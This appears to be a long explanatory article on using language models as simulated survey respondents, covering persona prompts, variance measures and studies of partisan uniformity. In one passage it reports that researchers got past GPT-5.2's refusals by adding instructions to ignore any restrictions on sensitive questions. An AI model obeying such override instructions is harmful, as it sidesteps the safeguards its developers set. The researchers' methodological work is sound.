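# Why simulated survey respondents fail on politically polarized questions, and whether safety tuning is a cause

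## How a language model is made to answer a survey, and how its answers are scored

A simulated respondent is a language model that a researcher has prompted to answer a survey as a described person would, such as a retired Republican man from Ohio or a young liberal woman who never attends church. A language model is a program that takes text and computes how probable each possible next word is. It writes by choosing one word after another according to those probabilities. If a researcher prompts the model with a thousand different descriptions, the output looks like a poll's data file. Researchers call a set of simulated respondents a silicon sample.

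The practice has spread beyond universities, and market-research firms and startups now sell simulated panels (Wang, Shan and Ku, *Necessary for What?*, 2026). In 2026 the Pew Research Center, a large US polling organisation, built "digital twins" of its own panelists by giving a model each person's demographic profile and earlier answers. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins estimated the public mood poorly, especially for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. A companion chapter by Smith and five Pew colleagues, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), reports that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look almost universal.

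On partisan questions, meaning those on which supporters of rival parties give clearly different answers, this sameness can be so extreme that every simulated respondent, or every one from the same party, gives the same answer. A common explanation is the training that makes commercial models cautious and politically neutral. Whether that explanation is right depends a good deal on how the models produce their answers and on what researchers measure when they call those answers too uniform.

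Pollsters have good reason to want a substitute for human respondents, who are hard to reach and expensive to survey. Pew's telephone response rate fell from 36% in 1997 to 6% in 2018, according to an article by Berger, Schneier and colleagues for Harvard's Ash Center. Pew now relies on a standing panel of randomly recruited adults, and 86% of those it sampled in June 2026 responded (3,488 of 4,069). But the rate falls to 3% after counting everyone who turned down the recruitment survey or has since dropped out, according to Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026). One provider charges tens of thousands of dollars for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people, a machine learning researcher reports in AM 920 The Answer's *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys*. Using a language model avoids weeks of fieldwork and costs far less; one of the three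 experiments in the study that founded the method cost $29.

### One run, step by step

That study was *Out of One, Many* (2022), by Argyle, Busby and colleagues, published in *Political Analysis* in 2023. Its vote-choice experiment is still a good guide to the basic procedure.

A run starts with real survey respondents, whom Argyle and colleagues took from the American National Election Studies (ANES), an academic survey of US voters. They used up to ten facts about each person: race or ethnicity, gender, age, party, ideology from liberal to conservative, interest in politics, church attendance, whether the person discussed politics with family and friends, feelings about the flag, and state of residence. A template turned these facts into a short first-person backstory. A backstory from another experiment in the same study includes the lines "Politically, I am a strong Republican. Racially,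 I am white. I am male." Text that tells the model whom to answer as is called a persona prompt.

GPT-3, the OpenAI model in the study, could only continue a text, so Argyle and colleagues posed the question by ending the backstory with an unfinished sentence, "In 2016, I voted for", and looked at what came next. With a newer chat model, a researcher can give the question and the answer options and ask for one of them. Many researchers also supply more than demographics. Wang and colleagues gave each model eight of the person's answers to other questions. Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, supplied a demographic profile, 28 earlier answers word for word, the new questions with their options, and the share of the population giving each response. Researchers usually ask one question at a time and reset the model after each prompt, according to *The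 conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026).

The researcher can then get an answer from the model in several ways. Argyle and colleagues read the model's probabilities directly. They added up the probability of every way of writing one candidate's name ("Trump", "Donald", "TRUMP" and so on), did the same for the rival, and rescaled the two totals to sum to 1. Researchers can instead let the model write an answer, which amounts to one random draw from its probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely words. Argyle and colleagues set it to 0.7 where they generated text, and noted that this made answers more predictable but less diverse. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight procedures. Some force the model to pick from the valid options, some let it write freely and then classify the text,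 and some ask it to state a percentage for every option.

The choice among these methods can change the results. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model gave the same answer in all 200 repeated calls, yet put the split at 70 to 30 when the prompt asked for the distribution. Always taking the most probable answer can also remove disagreement. If a model assigns every simulated Democrat an 80% probability of supporting a policy, this method will produce 100% support among Democrats, whereas random draws will produce about 80%.

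Finally the researcher sets the simulated answers beside the human ones. Using real respondents' backstories has a particular advantage at this stage. The people who write on the internet are not a representative sample of voters, so a model's unprompted opinions are no guide to the public's. Argyle and colleagues therefore split the problem in two. If B stands for a backstory and V for a vote, the share voting a given way is

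P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B),

where the sum runs over all backstories. The survey supplies P(B), the mix of people, and the model has to supply only P(V | B), the probability of the vote given the person. A silicon sample can have exactly the right number of elderly Republicans and still go wrong about what elderly Republicans think.

Some traits in a persona prompt affect a model's answers more than others. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) tested this by removing traits and measuring how far the model's answers were from the human answers. Its measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The divergence was 0.090 with the full profile, 0.098 without ideology, 0.186 without ideology and party, and 0.265 with no profile. The other traits therefore also shift the overall distribution, but of the eight examined,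 only ideology and party did much to reproduce how the matching human groups answer. A typical prompt therefore contains little that distinguishes one Democrat from another.

### The founding result

Argyle and colleagues found a close match between the simulated vote choices and those of the ANES respondents. The average simulated probability of voting for Mitt Romney in 2012 was 0.391, and the share of ANES respondents who voted for him was 0.404. For Donald Trump, the corresponding figures were 0.432 and 0.477 in 2016, and 0.472 and 0.412 in 2020, which was after the end of the model's training text.

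They also rounded each probability to a definite vote and compared it with the vote the person had reported. The two matched for 85% of respondents in 2012, 87% in 2016 and 89% in 2020. Among self-described strong partisans, the match was 97% in all three years. Among pure independents it was 59%, 62% and 53%, not far from the 50% expected from a coin toss.

Two further experiments gave similar results. In one, GPT-3 wrote lists of four words describing Democrats or Republicans, and 2,873 people judged whether these and human-written lists came from a human or a computer. They attributed 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's lists to humans. In the other, the model received a person's answers to eleven ANES questions and predicted the twelfth. The associations between answers were about as strong as in the human data. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association),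 differed by only 0.026 on average. Argyle and colleagues called this correspondence "algorithmic fidelity" and concluded that researchers could use silicon samples to explore hypotheses before paying for human ones.

The result was impressive for a 2020 model, but predicting votes is an easy test of whether a model captures disagreement within a party. Strong partisans seldom vote for the other side, so a model that predicts they will all vote for their own party's candidate misses very little disagreement. Questions about immigration or taxes are much harder because a sizeable minority of each party dissents.

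### The stages of training

The GPT-3 in that study was a base model, meaning one trained only to predict text. In this first stage of training, a program shows the model an enormous amount of text and adjusts the model, passage by passage, to make the word that actually came next more probable. The model's predictions depend heavily on context. Argyle and colleagues give the example that "home" is likely to follow "Can you come" and "bananas" is not, while changing "come" to "eat" reverses this. A backstory changes the probability of a vote in the same way.

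Base models are awkward to use because, when given a survey question, they may well continue with another survey question. Developers therefore train them further on many examples of requests paired with good replies, a step called instruction tuning, so that they answer the question. Nearly all the chatbots that the public uses are instruction-tuned.

Preference tuning usually follows. Human or automated raters compare replies to the same request, and further training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Raters may judge accuracy, clarity, tone or any other quality, and most of what they judge is unrelated to politics or danger.

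Safety tuning is the part of this later training that teaches a model to refuse or soften answers that its developer considers harmful or sensitive, such as instructions for making a weapon. Neutrality training teaches it not to take sides on contested political questions. If a user asks which party deserves to win, the model will typically summarize the case for each.

Much confusion in the debate comes from treating these overlapping terms as one thing. Safety and neutrality are aims that developers pursue largely through two methods, instruction tuning and preference tuning, often in the same round of training. So when a released model gives more uniform answers than its base model, safety tuning is only one possible cause. Rewarding a single preferred style of answer might also narrow a model's output on any subject, including harmless ones.

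### Measures of error and spread

The most common score is topline error. The topline is the share of the whole sample that gives each answer. For a yes-or-no question, the error is the gap between the simulated and human shares, in percentage points. For questions with more options, Wang and colleagues use the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute gaps for all the options. Some studies compare average scores on a numerical scale instead.

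A simulated survey can get the average answer about right and still get the spread of answers wrong. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), the predicted average was within 0.10 of the observed average on a 0 to 1 scale for 14 of 22 questions, but the simulated respondents agreed with one another more than the human respondents did.

Individual accuracy is the share of simulated respondents who give the same answer as the person they stand for. It means little without a baseline, because guessing the most popular answer for everyone is often right. In a survey taken after Taiwan's 2024 elections, Ku and colleagues found that this guess was correct 46.6% of the time. The best language model reached 52.1%, a modest gain. A conventional statistical model using only demographics reached 47.0%, and a random forest (a standard prediction method) trained on other respondents'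 answers to the same questions reached 58.3%.

To measure spread, Ku and colleagues use the variance ratio (VR), the standard deviation of the simulated answers divided by that of the human answers. A value of 1 means that the two spread equally, and a value below 1 means that the simulated answers vary too little. In *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025), VR instead stands for the variation ratio, the share of a group that does *not* give the group's most common answer, which can be calculated without a comparison with humans. Real groups can be surprisingly uniform by that measure. On the ANES abortion question, more than 95% of members gave the same answer in 40% of the study's demographic subgroups. Uniform answers in a silicon sample are therefore an error only where the people it imitates disagree.

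None of these numbers shows *where* the disagreement lies, and for partisan questions that is the important part. Total variance divides exactly into two pieces:

total variance = within-party variance + between-party variance.

Within-party variance is the average, weighted by party size, of the variance among members of the same party. Between-party variance depends on how far the party averages are from the overall average. When a yes-or-no question is scored 1 for yes and 0 for no, a group in which a share p says yes has variance p(1 − p). This is largest, at 0.25, when the group splits evenly.

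### A worked example

In a hypothetical survey, half the respondents are Democrats, 80% of whom support a policy, and half are Republicans, 30% of whom support it. Overall support is 55%, so the total variance is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475.

The variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 among Democrats and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 among Republicans. The within-party variance is the average of the two, 0.185. Each party's average is 0.25 from the overall average of 0.55, so the between-party variance is 0.25² = 0.0625. Together they make up the total variance of 0.2475. About three quarters of the variance therefore comes from disagreement within the parties, even though the parties are 50 points apart.

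Now suppose four language models simulate this sample. Model A has everyone support the policy. Model B has every Democrat support it and every Republican oppose it. Model C always picks a middle option, "neither support nor oppose", which counts as 0.5. Model D declines to answer.

| | Democrats | Republicans | Average | Within-party variance | Between-party variance | Total variance | Variance ratio |
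|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real respondents | 80% support | 30% support | 0.55 | 0.185 | 0.0625 | 0.2475 | 1 |
| Model A | all support | all support | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model B | all support | all oppose | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.005 |
| Model C | all in the middle | all in the middle | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model D | no answers | no answers | none | none | none | none | none |

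Model A's failure is easy to detect. Its topline is 45 points too high, its variance ratio is 0, and its individual accuracy is 55%, the same as guessing the majority answer for every respondent.

Model C also gives nearly the same answer for every persona, but its average of 0.50 is close to the human average of 0.55. It would look quite good in a study that reported only averages. Comparing the shares of each answer reveals the failure, because all of the simulated respondents chose an option that none of the real ones did.

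Model D's result depends on how the researcher handles missing answers. Ahnert and colleagues count invalid responses as wrong when they score individual answers. A researcher who recoded refusals as the middle option would turn Model D into Model C, and one who forced the model to choose among the valid options would never see a refusal. Dropping refusals can distort the result if the model refuses more often for some groups than others. If a model answered as the real Democrats do but refused to answer for any Republican, the remaining sample would show 80% support.

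Model B's topline is off by only 5 points and its total variance is only slightly too high, so a researcher who checked both would pass it. Yet all its personas within each party give the same answer. The total variance looks right because extra variance between the parties makes up for the missing variance within them. The gap between the parties is 100 points instead of 50, which makes the between-party variance four times the human figure. Scoring each party separately reveals errors of 20 points for Democrats and 30 for Republicans.

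Individual accuracy is a worse measure still, because it favours Model B, which gives everyone their party's majority answer. Model B is right about the 80% of Democrats who support the policy and the 70% of Republicans who oppose it, or 75% of people overall, and no method that knows only a person's party can do better. A silicon sample with exactly the right shares in each party, assigned to individuals at random, would match 68% of Democrats (0.8² + 0.2²) and 58% of Republicans (0.3² + 0.7²), for an average of 63%. It scores 12 points lower than Model B even though its distribution of opinion is correct and Model B shows no disagreement within either party. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* reports results that suggest the same trade-off in real models. An 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama was often less accurate than the others in the study, and also less uniform.

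## Comparisons with real surveys on partisan questions

The party-line pattern, in which all personas of the same party give the same answer, is the most common of the four failures in that example when simulated respondents are compared with human surveys. Researchers have also found questions that nearly every persona answers alike, and occasional refusals, but almost no cases in which a whole sample chooses the middle option.

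These results are hard to reconcile with the simplest form of the safety explanation. A model that had learned to avoid taking sides should dodge partisan questions, but most of these models answer them as a loyal party member would. However, one polling company found that its simulated Democrats and Republicans answered too similarly, and this seems to be partly because of how it built them.

### Two early warnings

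The first warning came in 2023, when Santurkar and colleagues compared the opinions of US demographic groups with those that models express when given no persona. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 assigned more than 99% probability to approval of President Joe Biden. The online literature review *AI-generated survey data* cites this figure as a sign that tuning on human ratings collapses the diversity of opinion. It also reports that every human group in the comparison was closer to the public as a whole than any of the models were.

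This is a nearly pure example of the single-answer pattern. But a model answering without a persona gives its default opinion, which shouldn't be expected to reflect the range of views in a population. For silicon samples, it matters more whether adding personas restores the disagreement.

In 2023, a team of political scientists tested whether ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo could reproduce people's answers to the feeling thermometer, a survey question that asks them to rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The team gave the model profiles of 7,530 people from the 2016 and 2020 ANES, including their party and ideology, and had it rate parties, racial and religious groups, liberals, conservatives and others as each person would. Every simulated average fell within one standard deviation of the human average, which is a loose test, and the model largely reproduced the order from best-liked to least-liked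 group.

Within both parties, simulated respondents were more extreme than real ones. Simulated Democrats, for example, liked liberals more and conservatives less than real Democrats did. The team also measured how much more warmly partisans rated their own side than the other side. The average gap was close, at about 60 points among simulated partisans and 55 among real ones, but the standard deviation was 16.1 among simulated partisans, about half the 31.4 among real ones. A researcher who used the simulated figures to plan a survey would recruit roughly a tenth of the people needed, a danger that *AI-generated survey data* also points out.

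So personas restored some disagreement, mostly between the parties. But both models are long obsolete, and a newer one might simulate the differences among Democrats more accurately.

### Party as nearly the whole person

Newer models still seem to have the problem. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) compares three of them with three US surveys. In the first survey, 622 workers on the online marketplace MTurk answered 14 questions about climate, financial regulation, infrastructure spending, veterans' care and taxes. The second was the 2024 General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running national survey. The comparison used 856 of its respondents and 12 of its questions, on subjects such as redistribution, guns, abortion and civil liberties. In the third, 1,284 people rated federal spending in five areas.

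Bang and colleagues split each survey into two random halves and simulated the people in one of them. Each persona prompt gave age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. For the two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Google's Gemma-4-26B, they drew each answer at random according to the model's probabilities for the answer options. Always taking the most likely answer would have removed disagreement by itself. Probabilities were not available for OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, so they used its written answers.

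The table gives their results as ratios to the human figures, so 1 is a perfect match. The within-party column shows the variance ratio for people of the same party.

| Model | Survey | Gap between the parties | Spread within a party | Share of variance that party explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | MTurk | 1.84 | 0.91 | 3.18 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | GSS | 1.39 | 0.83 | 2.46 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Federal spending | 1.55 | 0.87 | 2.74 |
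| Gemma-4-26B | MTurk | 1.76 | 0.56 | 4.30 |
| Gemma-4-26B | GSS | 1.56 | 0.63 | 3.21 |
| Gemma-4-26B | Federal spending | 1.76 | 0.62 | 3.70 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | MTurk | 2.23 | 0.41 | 7.56 |

Sampling noise cannot explain this. When Bang and colleagues compared one set of real respondents with another, the within-party ratio was between 1.00 and 1.04, and the ratio for party's share of the variance was between 1.01 and 1.20.

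A rough calculation can estimate how much of the variance party explains in the GPT-6.1-Sol sample. Suppose party explained 10% of the variance among the real respondents, which fits the ratios in the table. Of 100 units of human variance, 10 would then lie between the parties and 90 within them. The simulated gap between the parties was 2.23 times as wide, which raises the between-party variance to about 50 units (10 × 2.23²). The spread within parties was 0.41 times the human one, which cuts the within-party variance to about 15 units (90 × 0.41²). Party would then account for 50 of 65 units, or 77%. The variance ratio for the whole sample would still be about 0.8, the square root of 0.65. A researcher who checked only the total spread would see a mild shortfall and miss that the variance within parties had fallen by five-sixths.

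The simulated people were also too consistent across issues, and almost all of them answered as ideologues would. Their answers on unrelated subjects, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as humans' answers. Bang and colleagues explain this with political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 argument that most citizens form their opinions issue by issue, and that ideological consistency is mainly a habit of the politically engaged. A real Republican who follows politics little may want lower taxes and stricter climate rules and see no tension between them.

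GPT-6.1-Sol, the most capable of the three models, had the worst figures on every measure. Its results are not entirely comparable with the others, because it answered all the questions for a persona together, with its earlier answers in context, while the other two models answered each question separately. This may have made its answers more consistent. It was also tested on only one of the three surveys. The difference between Qwen and Gemma is perhaps more informative. The two are similar in size and received the same profiles, yet Gemma lost far more of the disagreement within parties on every survey. Model size alone therefore does not determine the loss. Something in how developers build or train the models affects it, and safety tuning is one of several possible causes.

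### Differences between groups, too large and too small

A model can also make simulated respondents divide by party on questions where real people don't. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) compared how much of the variation in answers a trait such as political leaning explains among real people and among simulated ones. They used ten attitude questions from the GSS and sixteen from the World Values Survey, which covers 63 countries. They tested four models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two versions of Llama, with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

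Chen and colleagues' most striking example is confidence in banks. Political leaning explains about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' answers, but it explained up to about 67% in the simulated answers. They simulated only about 100 respondents per question, so a grouping into seven categories would seem to explain about 6% by chance alone, far less than the 67% observed. They found some exaggeration for nearly every combination of question and group in both surveys, and the more capable models exaggerated at least as much as the smallest one.

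Such samples contain little information about individuals. Chen and colleagues built a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with a given set of demographic traits. No model did better than tie with the table on the GSS questions, and every model was 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table on the World Values Survey. The table is a demanding baseline because it draws on thousands of human answers to the same question, which a researcher asking a new question would not have. Still, the comparison shows that role-play added nothing to what the demographic traits already implied. The models reproduced the overall distribution of answers reasonably well, so toplines alone would not have revealed this weakness.

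Smith and colleagues found two faults in Pew's simulated respondents, near-universal answers and exaggerated group differences. One mechanism could produce both, even though groups that all give the same answer do not differ. Suppose a model gives everyone in a group the view of its majority. If 70% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans support a policy, all the personas will support it, and the real 10-point gap will vanish. If 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans support it, every Democratic persona will support it and every Republican persona will oppose it, so the real 20-point gap will become 100 points.

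This would also help explain a result that seems to contradict Chen and colleagues. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada, on topics from health and crime to politics and values. Depending on the topic, the models either exaggerated the differences between groups or compressed them. On questions about access to services, for instance, the differences disappeared. The models also rarely reproduced which groups differed most. Ratto looked at sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment, but not party, so the study does not directly test the party-line pattern. It does show that the models' answers for particular groups were less accurate than simply using the survey's overall average for every group.

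Errors are larger for some groups than for others. Ratto found lower accuracy for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. That fits the large errors of Pew's digital twins for Black adults. The twins' large errors for Republicans, which Smith also reports, could arise because simulated Republicans disagree too little with one another, or equally because their answers lean too far left overall. These are separate faults, and a larger average error for one party does not distinguish between them.

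### Adding hundreds of answers about each person

A model given a persona with only six or ten traits has to rely largely on group tendencies. More information about each person should help, and the startups that sell digital twins depend on this idea. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested it unusually thoroughly. Each twin had access to one person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions on personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other topics. The team then ran 19 new studies with the same people and compared their answers with their twins' answers on 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job.

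The correlation between people and their twins averaged 0.20, compared with 0.145 when the prompt included only 14 demographic traits and 0.08 when it included no personal information. On an accuracy scale where 1 means that every twin gave exactly its human's answer, the full twins scored 0.748 and the demographic personas 0.746. Random answers scored 0.629, so both were only about 0.12 above random answers. The hundreds of extra answers in the full twins' prompts made them slightly better at ranking people but hardly more accurate at predicting what each person said.

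The twins' answers also varied less than the human ones. Peng and colleagues list five distortions: "insufficient individuation", stereotyping, ideological bias, poorer representation of some groups, and a tendency to be more rational than people are. On average, the twins' mean answer was 0.35 human standard deviations from the real mean. The team estimates that this makes a whole sample of twins about as accurate as the average of ten real people's answers.

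Most of these outcomes concerned nonpartisan subjects, such as creativity, privacy, luxury goods and the job market, so they are weaker evidence about Democrats and Republicans than the GSS comparisons. But their breadth helps in assessing the safety explanation, because special caution about politics cannot explain why simulated shoppers are too much alike. Either a broader cause affects all these subjects, or partisan questions have an additional cause of their own.

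### The questions that pollsters ask most often

Verasight's tests seem to show the opposite, since simulated respondents did best on partisan questions. The company sells access to a panel of human respondents, so it has a commercial interest in the failure of simulated ones, and it advises against relying on them. But it publishes its prompts and question wordings, so readers can see where some of the errors come from. Its findings in favour of simulated respondents deserve some extra weight because they go against its commercial interest.

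In the first test, *Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025) used the profiles of 1,500 adults whom Verasight had surveyed that June. The average error ranged from 4 to 23 points across OpenAI models and was lowest for GPT-4o-mini. That model put approval of President Donald Trump at 39%, compared with 42% in the real survey, but it put disapproval among Black adults at 85%, compared with 70%. The simulated Black adults conformed too closely to the majority view of their group, which leans Democratic, much as simulated partisans conform too closely to the party line.

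Morris added a question that could not have appeared in the model's training text, on whether to limit local zoning rules so that developers can build more homes. Among real respondents, 28% wanted to limit the rules, 43% wanted to keep them and 29% did not know. The simulated respondents reversed this result, with 59% for limiting the rules, 41% for keeping them and none undecided.

The "don't know" answers are missing, although a cautious or neutral model should produce too many of them. A simple explanation is that the prompt asked for the response "that you think is most likely" for the persona. That instruction removes minority answers whatever the model has learned about the public.

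A second round used GPT-5 and added voting records and opinions on tariffs to some prompts. Morris, Leff and Enns (2025), in *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*, report that the best version came within one point on the generic ballot, which asks which party's candidate people would vote for in their congressional district. But with the fullest profiles, the error was 11.3 points on a question that is surely as partisan, whether to deport most undocumented immigrants or give them a path to legal status.

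In a third, much broader comparison, *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, Morris and Leff (2026) compared GPT-5.2's answers with those of 2,000 adults on 52 single-answer questions. The average error across all answer options was 14.5 points, with the smallest error in politics (12.1) and the largest in health care (23.4). Some of the smallest errors on individual questions were on heavily politicized subjects, such as restrictions on Black Lives Matter protests (2.5 points) and whether capitalism works for the average American (3.4), while some of the largest were on personal experiences, such as inadequate medical care (30 points).

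Morris and Leff also suggest that the model falls back on more even distributions when it is uncertain. They base this on a regression of the simulated shares on the real ones, which had a slope of 0.82, so an option 10 points more popular among people was on average only 8.2 points more popular in the simulation. The slope does not establish this, because it depends on how well the two sets of shares correlate as well as on how widely each is spread. A model that often gave extreme shares to the wrong options could also have a slope below 1.

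The results for questions that allowed several answers suggest the opposite. Across all personas, the model never selected 24 of the 77 options, including one that 40% of the real respondents chose.

The same test provides the clearest evidence of refusals in these comparisons. After switching to GPT-5.2, Morris and Leff had to get past guardrails against generating the attitudes of minority groups, so they added instructions telling the model to ignore any restrictions on sensitive questions. Safety training did interfere, but the researchers noticed the problem and dealt with it before they collected the data. The large errors that remained came from answers the model did give. It is harder to tell whether safety training shaped those answers too, since telling a model to ignore its restrictions does not undo its training.

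*Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, June 2026) describes Verasight's most ambitious attempt to simulate survey respondents. The system starts with 1,000 adults from census records. Statistical models trained on about 15,000 Verasight interviews then estimate each person's party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of their own finances and sources of news. GPT-5.4 receives the completed profile and assigns a probability to every answer option on 16 questions.

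The average error was 6.6 points, less than half that of the January test, though on a different and mostly political set of questions. The system missed by 1.8 points on the generic ballot and 2.1 on Trump's approval, close to the error that a real poll of 1,000 people would have. The largest error, 12.8 points, was on how much people had heard about a US military strike in Venezuela that took place after the model's training. Raising the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 changed the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, as one would expect if the errors come from the model and not from chance. The company has since reported that synthetic polls missed the margins in 14 Senate races by more than polling averages did, in Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*

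The system did less well on some other partisan questions. It was off by 9.2 points on deporting all undocumented immigrants and by 8.8 on statehood for Washington, DC, both of which divide the parties sharply. Presidential approval and the generic ballot have two advantages over these questions. Pollsters have asked them thousands of times, so the training text contains many of the results. Morris and colleagues also report that party, ideology and past vote explain more than 95% of the variance in the answers. Verasight's results don't show how much each advantage helps, because the same questions have both.

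The second advantage explains much of the difference between these results and those of the other tests. Members of the same party mostly agree on presidential approval, as they do on vote choice in the founding study, so a model that tends to give the party-line answer makes much smaller errors there than on taxes or immigration. A researcher who validates a silicon sample on presidential approval is therefore using one of the few partisan questions on which the typical failure hardly shows.

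### How the topline can be right when the parties are wrong

Even on questions with plenty of dissent, a topline can come out well, because it is an average of the party shares. Its error is therefore an average of the party errors:

topline error = Σ w × e,

where w is each party's share of the sample and e is the error for that party, positive if the simulated share is too high and negative if it is too low. Party-line answers tend to produce errors with opposite signs, which is why Model B in the worked example could be wrong by +20 and −30 points in the two parties and by only 5 points overall.

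The errors also cancel when a model makes both parties too moderate. It puts support too low among Democrats and too high among Republicans, so the topline still looks accurate. An accurate topline therefore doesn't show whether a sample is too polarized or not polarized enough.

In Verasight's June figures, nearly half of the error within party groups cancelled out when the groups were combined. The average error was 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. If the three groups' errors had always pointed in the same direction, the topline error would have been around 12 points, but it was 6.6.

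Bang and colleagues adjusted the simulated answers to match known human results, which only partly solved the problem. They first made the overall simulated result for each question match the human one. On the MTurk questions, answers on unrelated issues were still too strongly correlated, by a factor of 1.54 for Qwen and 2.43 for Gemma. They then matched the shares within each party as well. This removes the excess gap between the parties by construction, but the correlations between answers still differed from the human ones by more than two samples of people differ from each other.

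Party shares don't show whether the same people dissent on different issues. Suppose that 20% of Democrats break with their party on taxes and 20% on climate. If the same people dissent on both, 20% of Democrats dissent on two issues and 80% on none. If the two opinions are unrelated, 4% dissent on both (0.2 × 0.2) and 32% on exactly one. The party shares are the same in either case. Real people fall somewhere in between. When Bang and colleagues drew each answer independently from the real party shares, with no language model involved, correlations between unrelated issues were about half as strong as among humans. A simulated sample can therefore have correct toplines, and after correction even correct party shares, but still contain people with the wrong combinations of opinions.

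### Two parties too close together

The results conflict most on the distance between the parties. Bang and colleagues found that the simulated gap was 1.4 to 2.2 times too large, and in the feeling-thermometer experiment, simulated partisans were also too hostile to the other side. But in Verasight's June test, simulated Democrats were not left-leaning enough and simulated Republicans were not right-leaning enough. Morris and colleagues describe each party's answers as biased towards an even split.

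This resembles the neutral behaviour that the safety explanation predicts, but it differs from the middle-option pattern, in which answers are nearly constant. GPT-5.4 gave each persona a probability for every option. On a yes-or-no question, a party in which these probabilities average 60 to 40 contains more disagreement than one that really divides 80 to 20. If anything, the sample had too much variance within the parties and too little between them.

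The way Verasight assembled its personas is a likely cause. Census records do not include party, so the company estimated it, using separate statistical models for party, ideology and vote. Unless a further step links these estimates, a persona can easily get a combination that is rare among real people, such as a conservative Democrat who voted for Trump. The sample prompt in the report describes a "very liberal" independent who did not vote, which is possible but not typical. Even a perfect model would give moderate answers for such personas, and the simulated parties would move closer together.

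One result in the report, which Morris and colleagues found paradoxical, supports this reading. The pull towards an even split did not affect Black voters, young people or college graduates, all of whom lean Democratic. Race, age and education come straight from the census record, whereas party is an estimate. If GPT-5.4 generally moderated political answers, we would expect the same pull in those groups.

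The answer format probably contributed too. Verasight's earlier prompts asked for one answer per persona, which tends to turn a majority into unanimity. The June prompt asked for probabilities, which preserved minority views. It also told the model to give "don't know" a probability of 18 to 35% on less familiar policy questions, which reduces support for the party's majority position. After the first test, which used real respondents' own party and asked for a single answer each, Morris warned that simulated samples exaggerate polarization. Within a year, Verasight found that they understated it when the personas, model and answer format were different.

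Nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time on the same respondents, so their relative importance is uncertain. The comparison with Bang and colleagues still suggests that the party-line result better describes how models answer for a known partisan. They used each person's real party and ideology, and drew answers from the open models' probabilities instead of taking the most likely answer, but the simulated parties were still too far apart in every test.

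## Vote choice and foreign policy questions

When simulating American survey respondents, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave almost the same answer for every persona on the 2024 presidential vote and on US policy towards Gaza (Ye and Yoganarasimhan, 2026, *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*). This single-answer pattern rarely appears once a prompt includes personas, and this is apparently the only study to report it for vote choice and foreign policy together.

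They wanted to work out how pollsters could combine simulated answers with a limited number of human ones. For the political part of the test, they used the 2024 Cooperative Election Study (CES), a survey of more than 60,000 US adults. They chose 133 items, each with about 5,000 respondents, and gave Gemini each person's age, gender, race, education, income, state and party registration.

Ye and Yoganarasimhan suggest that safety training may discourage models from expressing partisan preferences. They offer this in a single sentence as "one possible explanation", and an experiment with one released model can't test it. Other studies of simulated voters, and the way their study counts failures, give reasons to doubt that safety training fully explains the failures.

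### Useless answers and constant answers

The study mainly measures how much weight a pollster should put on the simulated answers to each question. If Y is a person's real answer and S is the simulated one, the best weight is roughly

λ = Cov(Y, S) / Var(S),

limited to values between 0 and 1. The covariance in the numerator is positive if people with above-average answers tend to have simulated counterparts with above-average answers. When the simulated answers are the same for everyone, they contain no information about individuals and the weight is 0. But the weight is also 0 when the simulated answers vary a lot and have no relation to the real ones.

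Gemini's answers received zero weight, meaning they were useless, on 40 of the 133 items. These included the presidential vote, 7 of the 9 items on Gaza, and 5 of the 8 on Ukraine. Its answers to "Are you registered to vote?", by contrast, were 95% accurate and received a weight of 0.49. The answers were useless for 12 of the 17 items on the two wars (71%), compared with 27 of the other 115 items, excluding the presidential vote (23%). The war items fared much worse than the rest of the survey, but they made up only 30% of the items with zero weight.

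Ye and Yoganarasimhan ran the same analysis on a nonpolitical dataset, in which GPT-4o answered as digital twins of about 2,000 Americans. The simulated answers received zero weight on 26 of 68 questions (38%), a higher share than in the political survey. Sixteen of the 68 questions tested how people predict repeated random events, and the average weight on them was 0.00, a result that safety training is unlikely to have caused. The two analyses used different models and profiles, so their percentages aren't strictly comparable, but a zero weight does not by itself indicate political caution.

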